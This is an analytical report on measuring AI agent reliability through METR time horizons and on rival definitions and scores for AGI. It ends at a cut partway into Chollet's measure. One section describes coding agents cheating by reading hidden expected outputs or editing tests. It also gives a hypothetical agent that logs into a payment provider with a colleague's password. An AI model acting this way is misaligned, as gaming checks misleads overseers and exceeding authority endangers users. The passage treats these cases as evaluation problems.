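The result measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work unattended. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Small tasks also don't add up to a long one, so METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The human used for comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project well, so an 8-hour horizon doesn't amount to a day of an experienced employee's work.

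### Why the 80% horizon can be so short

The measured time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR tested in late 2025, depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite, the highest at that point. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

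Compounding by itself would not produce such a large gap. If an agent has the same small chance of failure in every minute of human task time, its success probability is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which is the continuous version of $p^n$. The ratio of the horizons is then

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{\ln 2} \approx 0.32$$

so the 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. The real one was less than a third of that.

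The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. If 16% of tasks at every length were beyond the agent, and it had a constant failure rate on the rest, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would give an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, the same as METR's figure. The 16% is only an illustration, and the true pattern is surely messier, but a fairly small share of impossible tasks is enough to produce this result. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its own horizon.

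If this is roughly right, an agent could become much more dependable just by recognising the tasks it can't do. In the same example, an agent that declined the impossible 16% of tasks would have an 80% horizon of about two hours on the rest.

Part of the gap may also come from the fit. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks between 2 and 30 human minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI systems. In a range like this, a tiny change in success rate can move the horizon from one end to the other, and 27 minutes is close to the top of the range. They also report that giving all systems the same $\beta$ predicts held-out results better than fitting one for each system, on 11 of 12 measures. When the slope is shared, every system has the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons, so some of Opus 4.5's unusually wide gap could be noise in its own slope. (Nguyen and Fithian used METR's newer suite,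 so their results needn't carry over exactly.)

Data from real work suggest that it isn't all noise. According to OpenAI figures in the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's coding agents complete 46% of its research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length should square the success rate, lowering it to 21%. The actual drop to 35% reduces the odds of success by a little over a third, close to the one-third drop per doubling that Opus 4.5's two horizons imply. The two groups may contain different kinds of task, so the close match is partly luck, but in both cases success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict.

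### How far to trust the numbers

A high-stakes user would want a 99% horizon, and METR doesn't publish one. It says that this would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that the result would be much more sensitive to broken tasks and to the choice of method. Extending the Opus 4.5 figures shows how sensitive:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, extended | 16% of tasks impossible |
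|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min | 27 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds | Never |

The last two columns agree on both figures that METR measured, but 99% reliability is possible on very short tasks in one and impossible at any task length in the other. Broken tasks limit scores in the same way as impossible ones. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks reject correct solutions, no system can honestly score 99%.

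The human times are another weak point. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, treating the human times as uncertain rather than exact. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it should. Accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Their doubling time, however, changes by less than 10% in every variation. This suggests that the horizons are more reliable for tracking a trend than for awarding a level at an exact threshold, such as eight hours.

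Horizons also become uninformative when agents succeed at nearly every task in the suite, because few failures remain to show where the curve falls. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". Since May 2026, METR's tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR replaced the chart on 20 November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can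 finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand. Newsroom America describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates, so the top of the new chart probably depends more on expert judgment than the old chart did.

### What makes an environment open-ended

A success rate only applies to conditions like those in the test. This is a bigger problem for agentic AI than for most software, because agents are meant to work in what the OECD calls "more open-ended, less predictable" environments. "Open-ended" is about as vague as "reasonable", but it has three parts that people can check separately.

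An environment has unspecified states if nobody can list in advance the situations the agent will meet. A coding agent in an unfamiliar company might find a payment system from 1998, two files with the same name, or a comment warning programmers not to change the next line. Conditions can change during a job or between jobs, for example because prices rise, colleagues edit the same files, or another agent bids for the same item. Success criteria are unclear if no rule written beforehand determines whether the agent has done what its user wanted, as with the goal "Make the checkout page less confusing."

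An environment can have any of these features without the others. An unfamiliar program with a complete set of tests has unspecified states, but it doesn't change and the tests define success. Weather forecasters face changing conditions, but anyone can check their forecasts the next day. A philosophy essay has unclear success criteria, even though nothing changes while the student writes it. Chess has none of the three features. It seems better to describe how open-ended an environment is in each respect than to classify it as open-ended or not.

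Unspecified states and changing conditions make it hard to predict from test results how an agent will perform in real use. Flehmig and colleagues conclude that this is the main threat to an agent's reliability in operation, because testing before release covers only some of the situations that can arise. They distinguish two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right response stays the same, as when a shop renames its payment files. In a semantic shift, the right response changes. If the shop starts taking a deposit and a final payment, two charges on one order are now correct, and an agent that still "fixes" them causes the kind of fault it used to repair, even though its skill and test scores may be unchanged.

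They argue that goal complexity, on the other hand, has no direct effect on reliability in operation, because developers establish before release that the system can handle its tasks. This follows from their assumption that the system starts with a perfect reliability score, which they admit is impossible in practice for complex agents. Without that assumption, a more complex goal usually means more steps and more chances to go wrong. As a remedy, they more convincingly propose a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs and a display of the system's internal workings that helps a person decide whether to step in. If failures are concentrated in particular tasks, as METR's data suggest, detecting even some of those tasks could help a lot.

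Open-endedness also limits how much reliability anyone can demonstrate. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row. This is laborious but straightforward in a fixed environment. If the environment changes every month, conditions may change before the tester has finished. When some of the environment's states are unspecified, the tester also has to decide which 300 cases are similar enough to count together.

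Unclear success criteria are an even bigger problem, because there may be no agreed success rate $p$ to measure. If two managers accept different redesigns of the same checkout page, the agent's success rate depends on which manager judges its work.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

Most benchmarks avoid these problems by using tidy tasks. METR says its tasks are self-contained, well-specified and much "cleaner" than real work, with success criteria that a program can check. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, which covers nearly all of what makes an environment open-ended. A program scores every task, which limits open-endedness and the need for value judgments. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents, it rarely has to save a scarce resource, and its mistakes seldom carry a heavy penalty.

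Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. An agent that can't finish a tidy four-hour task probably can't finish a messy one, so the horizon is a rough upper limit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also reports similar exponential trends, with different absolute horizons, in domains beyond software, including self-driving and computer use. But Witkin is right that a horizon measured on tidy tasks can't show that a system is reasonably reliable in open-ended environments. METR's own results support him, since its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

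Partial credit in a benchmark can also hide unreliability. Suppose a computer task, such as booking a trip and filing the expenses, has 20 checkpoints, and an agent independently passes each one 95% of the time. Its average partial score is 95%, but it completes the whole task only 36% of the time, and the second number is the one that matters to someone who needs the whole task done. A standard score in navigation research has a related problem. *Defining AI Agents* gives the formula, which multiplies each success by the ratio of the shortest route to the route taken. A robot that always arrives but takes twice the shortest route scores 0.5, as does one that arrives by the shortest route half the time and never arrives otherwise, so the score doesn't distinguish slowness from unreliability.

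Data from inside AI companies give some idea of how much agents' reliability differs between tidy and messy work. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of tasks that involve building environments for training and evaluating models and 25% of tasks that involve writing code to run and serve them. A single reliability figure for "research tasks" would depend mostly on the mix of tasks employees gave the agents.

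In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from such data that AI succeeds on 80% of real tasks lasting about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam has already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

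This comparison probably overstates the difference in reliability, because the two sides measure time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink to a factor of three or four. The long horizons are also projections from an index of general capability, not direct measurements. Even a threefold gap, though, would move a system down a level on many scales.

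The results are also poor where success depends on judgment. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees. Two of the six topped Epoch's own capabilities index. It's hard to know how often people would fail the same tests, since a new employee's first attempt at designing an evaluation might not be useful either. But if "open-ended" includes unclear success criteria, these tests are more suitable than fixing a bug with an automatic check, and the models do much worse on them.

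### Does reliability rise as fast as average success?

METR says that the trends for 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, and expects the same at higher reliability levels. In that sense reliability is keeping up, but a user may still wait a long time before a system can do their particular task reliably.

If horizons double every four months and the success curve keeps its shape, new models would take about 14 months to reach 80% success on a task at a current agent's 50% horizon, and nearly four years to reach 99%. These estimates use the shallow curve implied by the Opus 4.5 figures. With a constant failure rate, the same improvements would take about six and a half months and two years. These are extrapolations from one model's results, and the 99% figures are especially unreliable. But they show how an agent can have an impressive 50% horizon years before it is reliable enough to do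 the same tasks unchecked.

The evidence on progress is mixed. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% time horizon, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was no clear improvement, so average success seemed to be improving faster than reliability. By early 2026, Naam gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though the size of the increase is inexact because METR had changed its task suite and corrected a modelling error in between. In OpenAI's real work, average success on 2-to-4-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46%, but Naam finds that the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart. Agents can get much better at long tasks on average while the range of tasks people can safely leave to them grows little. OpenAI also warns that its employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents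 as the models improved, which could distort the trend in either direction.

None of this directly shows whether newer agents are more consistent when they repeat the same task. Nguyen and Fithian model the similarity between repeated runs, but they use one value for all 26 systems, so their estimate can't show a change from older to newer ones. A better test would measure how often each generation of models succeeds in all of, say, eight attempts at the same task, and then repeat this with small changes to the instructions and environment.

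### Cheating and exceeding the agent's authority

A success rate also depends on how evaluators score runs in which the agent cheats. A coding agent might pass a test by finding the expected output in a hidden file, or by editing the test. *Defining AI Agents* cites work from 2025 which found that agents often exploit such shortcuts and that evaluations seldom detect or penalise them. METR does look for them, using language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

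How a tester scores cheating can matter more than years of progress in the models. Suppose that in ten runs on tasks of a certain length, an agent succeeds without cheating in five, cheats in two and fails in three. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the tester leaves those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the agent's success curve were as shallow as Opus 4.5's and the scoring had a similar effect at other task lengths, leaving the runs out would give a 50% horizon about 2.4 times as long as counting them as failures, and counting them as successes would make it more than 4 times as long.

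Counting the runs as failures may underrate the agent's skill, since it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Leaving them out tends to favour an agent that cheats mainly on the tasks it can't do. Counting them as successes is hard to defend as a measure of programming, but it shows what the agent can achieve by any means available, which could be relevant to someone assessing dangerous abilities. For a condition about reliability, counting them as failures seems the best default, because the user asked for working code and didn't get it. When the choice makes a large difference, a single horizon is misleading and the evaluator should publish all three.

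An agent can also reach its goal by going beyond what its user authorised. It might stop the double charges by logging in to the payment provider with a password it found in a colleague's notes. The charges stop and the tests pass, so automatic scoring would count this as a success. Flehmig and colleagues measure reliability by completed tasks, so the agent's choice of method does not directly affect their measure. They add that a conflict between the method and human values can count as unreliability "from a broader safety perspective".

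Reliability seems to include respecting limits when those limits are part of the task. A sales assistant who meets every target by forging signatures isn't reliable. Similarly, the instruction "only use your own account" is as much a part of the job as "stop the double charges". So a run should count as a success only if the agent achieved the goal and respected the limits it was given.

Unstated limits are harder to deal with. An agent can't satisfy every unspoken wish, but a competent employee would know without being told not to use a colleague's password. Because success criteria in open-ended environments are unclear, testers will have to judge what a sensible person would have understood.

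These cases are also worth recording separately from other failures, because an agent that gives up wastes some of its user's time, while one that uses a stolen password could do harm that far outweighs the value of the task. More capable agents may also be better at getting around obstacles, so ordinary failures could become rarer while breaches become more common. If one agent gives up on 5% of its tasks, and another gives up on 4% and exceeds its authority on 1%, both have a 95% success rate, but almost everyone would prefer the first.

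## Expert-level breadth: which tasks, compared with whom

The working definition of AGI requires expert-level performance across most cognitive domains. Applying it requires a list of tasks, a group of people to compare the system with, and a rule for combining the results. Published frameworks differ in these choices, and a system that passes under one can score zero under another.

### Google DeepMind's table

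Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on both performance and generality. A "narrow" system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a "general" one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The example ratings in their table date from September 2023.

| Level | Condition | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
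| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

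A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 to be Competent at writing short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, so they rated them "Emerging AGI" overall.

The table follows six principles. A rating should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it, and should cover both performance and generality. Only cognitive tasks count, not physical ones. A system can qualify before anyone puts it to use. The tests should resemble tasks people value in real life, and the scale should have several levels instead of one endpoint.

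Leaving out physical tasks rules out some well-known tests of AGI, such as making coffee or cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues accept that physical skills make a system more general, but they don't consider them a prerequisite for AGI. They also allow that a system might need a body to learn certain things about the world. In that case, a body would be a means of reaching AGI rather than part of its definition.

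The table has no task list and no exact pass mark. Morris and colleagues call an older definition, "the cognitive tasks that people can typically do", ambiguous about which tasks and which people. They use percentiles to specify the comparison with people, but leave the choice of tasks to a future benchmark that testers would keep extending.

"Most cognitive tasks" could mean any share above half. Elsewhere, the paper predicts that the required share will be very high, though probably not 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. It also says a tester can show that a system isn't an AGI at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Taken literally, this would let a few failures disqualify a system that succeeds at thousands of tasks. A system at expert level on 70% of tasks would be an Expert AGI if "most" means a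 majority, but not under either of the stricter rules. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, set a higher bar in 2024, telling reporters that he uses AGI for AI that is at least as good as humans at "nearly all" cognitive things, according to ABC News' *Tech companies want to build artificial general intelligence*.

### Skilled adults, educated adults and experts

The choice of comparison group can greatly change a rating. Physicians make up less than 1% of adults in most countries, so an AI system that answers medical questions better than any layperson but worse than every physician is above the 99th percentile of all adults. Morris and colleagues compare systems only with people who have the relevant skill, so they would rate this one no higher than Emerging in medicine. The choice hardly matters for a common skill such as reading, because nearly all adults have it.

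Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They mean a single adult, and explicitly reject a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that well-educated people collectively know. A full score still requires mastery of every ability they test, so they describe it as the score of a "highly proficient" individual, not of a typical graduate.

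"Expert-level breadth" is a much higher standard. Nobody is at the 90th percentile of accountants, immunologists, poets and patent lawyers at once. An AI with expert-level performance in most cognitive domains would resemble the staff of a large university more than any one person on it. This standard makes sense for judging when AI could take over most office work, which is roughly how METR uses the term. But "human-level AI" is then a misleading description of the working definition, because a system could match any single human in breadth and still fall well short of that definition.

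### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

Hendrycks and colleagues take their task list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory using factor analysis, which finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard list has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory ones and define ten abilities for machines from the rest.

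Each ability is worth 10 points. The tests include recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation, planning a trip around the available flights, and saying whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
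| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, because they couldn't retain what they learned once a conversation ended.

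People call AI "jagged" because of this unevenness. Factor analysis can group human abilities because a person who is good at one tends to be good at others. GPT-5, with full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, doesn't follow that pattern, so a test that isolates one ability in people may measure a different one in a machine. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that top models do worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test made of pictures. When researchers describe the same puzzles in words, the models score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. For these models, then, the test largely measures vision. A weakness in vision can therefore lower a model's scores for reasoning, working memory and speed as well as for visual processing.

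Some of the point allocations within each ability are also debatable. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as keeping a musical beat, while the quality of the system's voice is worth three. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that CHC theory was developed long before anyone wanted a verdict on AI, but the weights and adapted tests were not. Support for the theory therefore doesn't automatically extend to the score.

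Some changes to the weights would make little difference. The older CHC list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability, and combining them again, with equal weights for the remaining nine, would raise GPT-5 from 57% to 61%. Dropping speed would raise it to 60%. A bigger change comes from counting the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory but gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability:

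$$G = 0.5\,\bar{g}_{\text{cognitive}} + 0.5\,g_{\text{sensorimotor}}$$

Under this formula, a system with perfect cognitive scores and no sensorimotor ability gets 50%. Whether to include physical skills therefore matters much more than how to divide up memory.

### One profile, several verdicts

Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. Its mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 90 + 0}{10} = 81$$

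so it seems to be about four fifths of the way to AGI. Its minimum is zero, so if a system is only as good as its weakest ability, it has made no progress at all. And under a rule that requires 90% on most abilities, it has already passed.

Hendrycks and colleagues know that their own average has this problem. They warn that a system with an overall score of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. Such a system could reach 90% only with full marks on everything else. They also compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

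Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average allows compensation, so that excellent mathematics can make up for a complete lack of memory. He argues that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, and that people with extreme imbalances tend to be impaired rather than highly intelligent. His alternative uses the generalised mean of the $n$ ability scores $s_i$:

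$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The number $p$ controls how much strong abilities can make up for weak ones. At $p=1$ the formula gives the ordinary mean. As $p$ falls, weak abilities pull the result down more, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates $M_p$ for every $p$ from −1 to 1 and averages the results. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, an earlier figure for its mean, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. The system in the example would drop from 81% to about 34%.

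These scores are less reliable than they look because they depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A true zero would make $M_p$ zero for every $p \le 0$, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.0001%. If he had used 1% instead, the system in the example would score about 51% rather than 34%. No realistic test could distinguish an ability of 1% from zero, so the score shouldn't depend this much on the difference.

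The same sensitivity exaggerates some improvements. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in memory storage, which rises from 0% to 30%. The mean rises by 3 points, while by his formula the coherence score more than doubles, to about 55%. He also points out that GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support for his measure, because a share of puzzles solved and an average of ten abilities are different quantities.

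A more basic problem is that the mean, the minimum and Fourati's formula all treat the ten abilities as interchangeable, when it matters a great deal which one is missing. A blind professor would score close to zero on visual processing but would still clearly have general intelligence. A professor who forgot every conversation overnight could be brilliant within a single day, but couldn't supervise a student or finish a book. All three measures would rate the two professors the same, because each has nine high scores and one near zero.

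Fourati is right that plain averages are a poor way to decide whether a system is an AGI, but a more sophisticated average isn't the best solution. A capability scale could instead name the abilities a general system needs, set a minimum for each, and apply a "most tasks" rule to the rest. People would still disagree about which abilities are essential, but evidence about real work could help settle that, so it is a better argument to have than one about $p$.

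### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a second framework, this time with a list of abilities and a test procedure. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten "faculties". Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking)
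- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Planning and social understanding have a much bigger role than in the list by Hendrycks and colleagues, and mathematics is no longer a separate category. Speed isn't a faculty either, partly because it depends on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it separately.

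The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each of ten faculties. Each task should isolate one ability where possible, and the tasks should vary in format and difficulty. They should also remain private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty, and the ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

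The framework doesn't combine the ten percentages or set a threshold for AGI. But Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. This is close to judging a system by its weakest faculty, which is much stricter than "most cognitive tasks", even though this framework and the 2024 one share three authors.

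They give the example of a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. Few people would manage this, though it sounds like an average person. If the faculties were independent, about one person in a thousand would do it. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, one in eleven would. A system that passes this test is therefore unusually well-rounded by human standards.

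However, the protocol can't show that a system is an expert. Its human sample consists of adults with at least an upper secondary education, sampled to represent the population. A broad sample is reasonable for a faculty such as attention, because no separate group of people "has the skill". But a system could outperform 99% of this sample on specialist problems without matching a single specialist, like the medical system that beats every layperson and no physician. "Expert-level breadth" also needs a comparison with skilled people, as in the 2024 table.

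### Does a workaround count?

The frameworks also disagree about how to treat a system that makes up for a weakness in some other way. For example, a coding agent that can't form long-term memories might write notes to a file and read them the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions". Their examples include a model that takes in an entire codebase as input because it can't remember the code between sessions, and a model that searches the internet because it can't reliably recall facts. They think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality, and that very long inputs are too inefficient and unwieldy for work that builds up over weeks.

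Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They argue that outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest of the system, and that results for the model alone are a poor guide to how the product will perform. They accept the awkward consequence that a better harness makes a system more intelligent, as if picking up a calculator made a person cleverer. They also recognize that testing a system's memory for history isn't meaningful when it has internet access.

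For a capability level, it seems better to count a workaround if it works. Morris and colleagues' principle of judging what a system can do, not how it does it, supports this, and we accept a person's use of a diary in the same way. But the test then has to be long enough to expose the workaround's limits. Notes may be enough for remembering an address from yesterday but not for retaining six months of small lessons about a client. Raters should also report whether the tools were available, because a zero for a model alone is a very different finding from a zero for a complete product.

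### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", rather than by a list of mental abilities. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this definition into a breadth requirement, that the system be capable across many kinds of work, and a separate requirement that it be able to do the work without a person directing every action.

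An advantage of an economic definition is that the tests can be real jobs, which combine skills in awkward ways. The definition also changes how much each gap in ability matters. In the example of nine scores of 90% and a zero, the system could still do most paid work if the zero were for judging music, but probably couldn't if it were for remembering last week, because so many jobs depend on knowing a client, a project or a set of colleagues.

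But the charter doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform. Almost any chatbot knows more tax law than the average adult, but a tax law firm needs to know how it compares with tax lawyers. Morris and colleagues think the definition best matches their Exceptional level, which starts at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. They also object that some tasks we associate with intelligence have no clear market value, and that measuring economic value seems to require deploying the system, which legal or social barriers can prevent even if the system is capable.

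Another difficulty is that AI can lower the price of the work it does. If AI makes translation almost free, translation stops being a large part of economically valuable work, and what remains is increasingly work AI can't do. If work is valued at current prices, AI might never outperform humans at most valuable work, even while it takes over one occupation after another. Fixing the list of work and its prices at a certain date, such as 2018, would solve this, but the charter doesn't do so.

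A purely financial threshold is worse. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone makes billions without being generally intelligent.

### Where the systems of 2026 stand

Few ratings on these scales have been published. In August 2026, the official website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with only three hypothetical systems. They say existing tests aren't good enough. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition to create new tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where the gaps were largest. The ratings in Morris and colleagues' table predate all of today's models.

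Companies instead publish benchmark scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Business Standard reports scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can automate a multi-step workflow.

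This may look like another jagged profile only because some tests are harder than others. A score of 41.4% could mean that the model is bad at office work, or that the test is so hard that a good office worker would get 30%. Without results from skilled people on the same tasks, nobody can convert these percentages into the levels of Morris and colleagues or compare them with one another. Fourati's second example has the same limitation. He applies his measure to the scores of four 2025 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on 17 benchmarks, and again finds unevenness that the mean hides. But the result depends on which benchmarks he includes, and some of the unevenness could come from the tests.

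OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the model's launch that people may look back on Astra as the model with which AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The published scores can't establish this claim on any of the cognitive scales or refute it on all of them. GPT-5's zero for memory storage was measured in 2025 on one model, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a fact about AI in general a year and several generations later.

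Updated scores would not be very hard to produce, because Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tasks so that anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Without a fixed set of questions to train on, companies also find it harder to inflate their scores. However, a score from 2027 might rest on different tests from one in 2025, and two graders may disagree, so a five-point rise between those years could simply reflect a more generous grader.

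### Is a general score useful?

A government may care less about AGI than about specific dangers. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, warns that AI could help terrorists create bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure. A general score would be a poor guide to either threat. GPT-5 already has full marks for science in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because the test covers what a well-educated adult would know. A successor that could also design a new pathogen would gain no points for that ability, although it would gain one for learning to keep a beat.

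Dan Hendrycks, the first author of both papers, treats the two approaches as compatible. *A Definition of AGI* lists other strategically important kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. They include AI that can engineer pandemic pathogens, AI that can attack critical infrastructure, and AI that can carry out all of AI research without human input.

Khoja and Hiscott argue for a general measure because it makes disagreements testable. If two people predict different dates for a score of 95% on the same scale, we can later check whose prediction was closer. The measure also shows which abilities a system lacks. They expect ordinary engineering to fix most of GPT-5's weaknesses, but think memory storage needs a breakthrough. A list of dangerous abilities wouldn't have included memory, even though a system that learned from each day's work could improve at everything on the list.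 Morris and colleagues add that the order in which a system gains skills can matter for safety, for example if it becomes good at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Showing that order requires a profile of scores for separate skills rather than a single score.

The main weakness in this case is that no one has shown how well the profiles predict anything. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to performance in real work, and that testing faculties is no substitute for testing a system on the job it will do. Until there is such evidence, a government deciding whether to restrict a model should rely on direct tests of the abilities it fears. A general profile is more useful for deciding what to test next. If a new model suddenly scored well on memory storage, for example, that would be a good reason to repeat the cyberattack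 and virology tests after the model had been in use for a few months.

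## Efficient skill acquisition: learning new tasks from little

A system may score high on a task because it worked the task out from a few examples, or because its developers trained it on thousands of similar examples. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these, so some definitions of AGI require the ability to learn new tasks as well as breadth.

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to learn a wide range of new tasks. He uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would also help with many other things. A chess program may have no such abilities. Its programmers can write the knowledge in or have it play an enormous number of games, which Chollet describes as a way to "buy" skill.

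### Chollet's measure

With slightly simplified notation, Chollet's formula for intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency is

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

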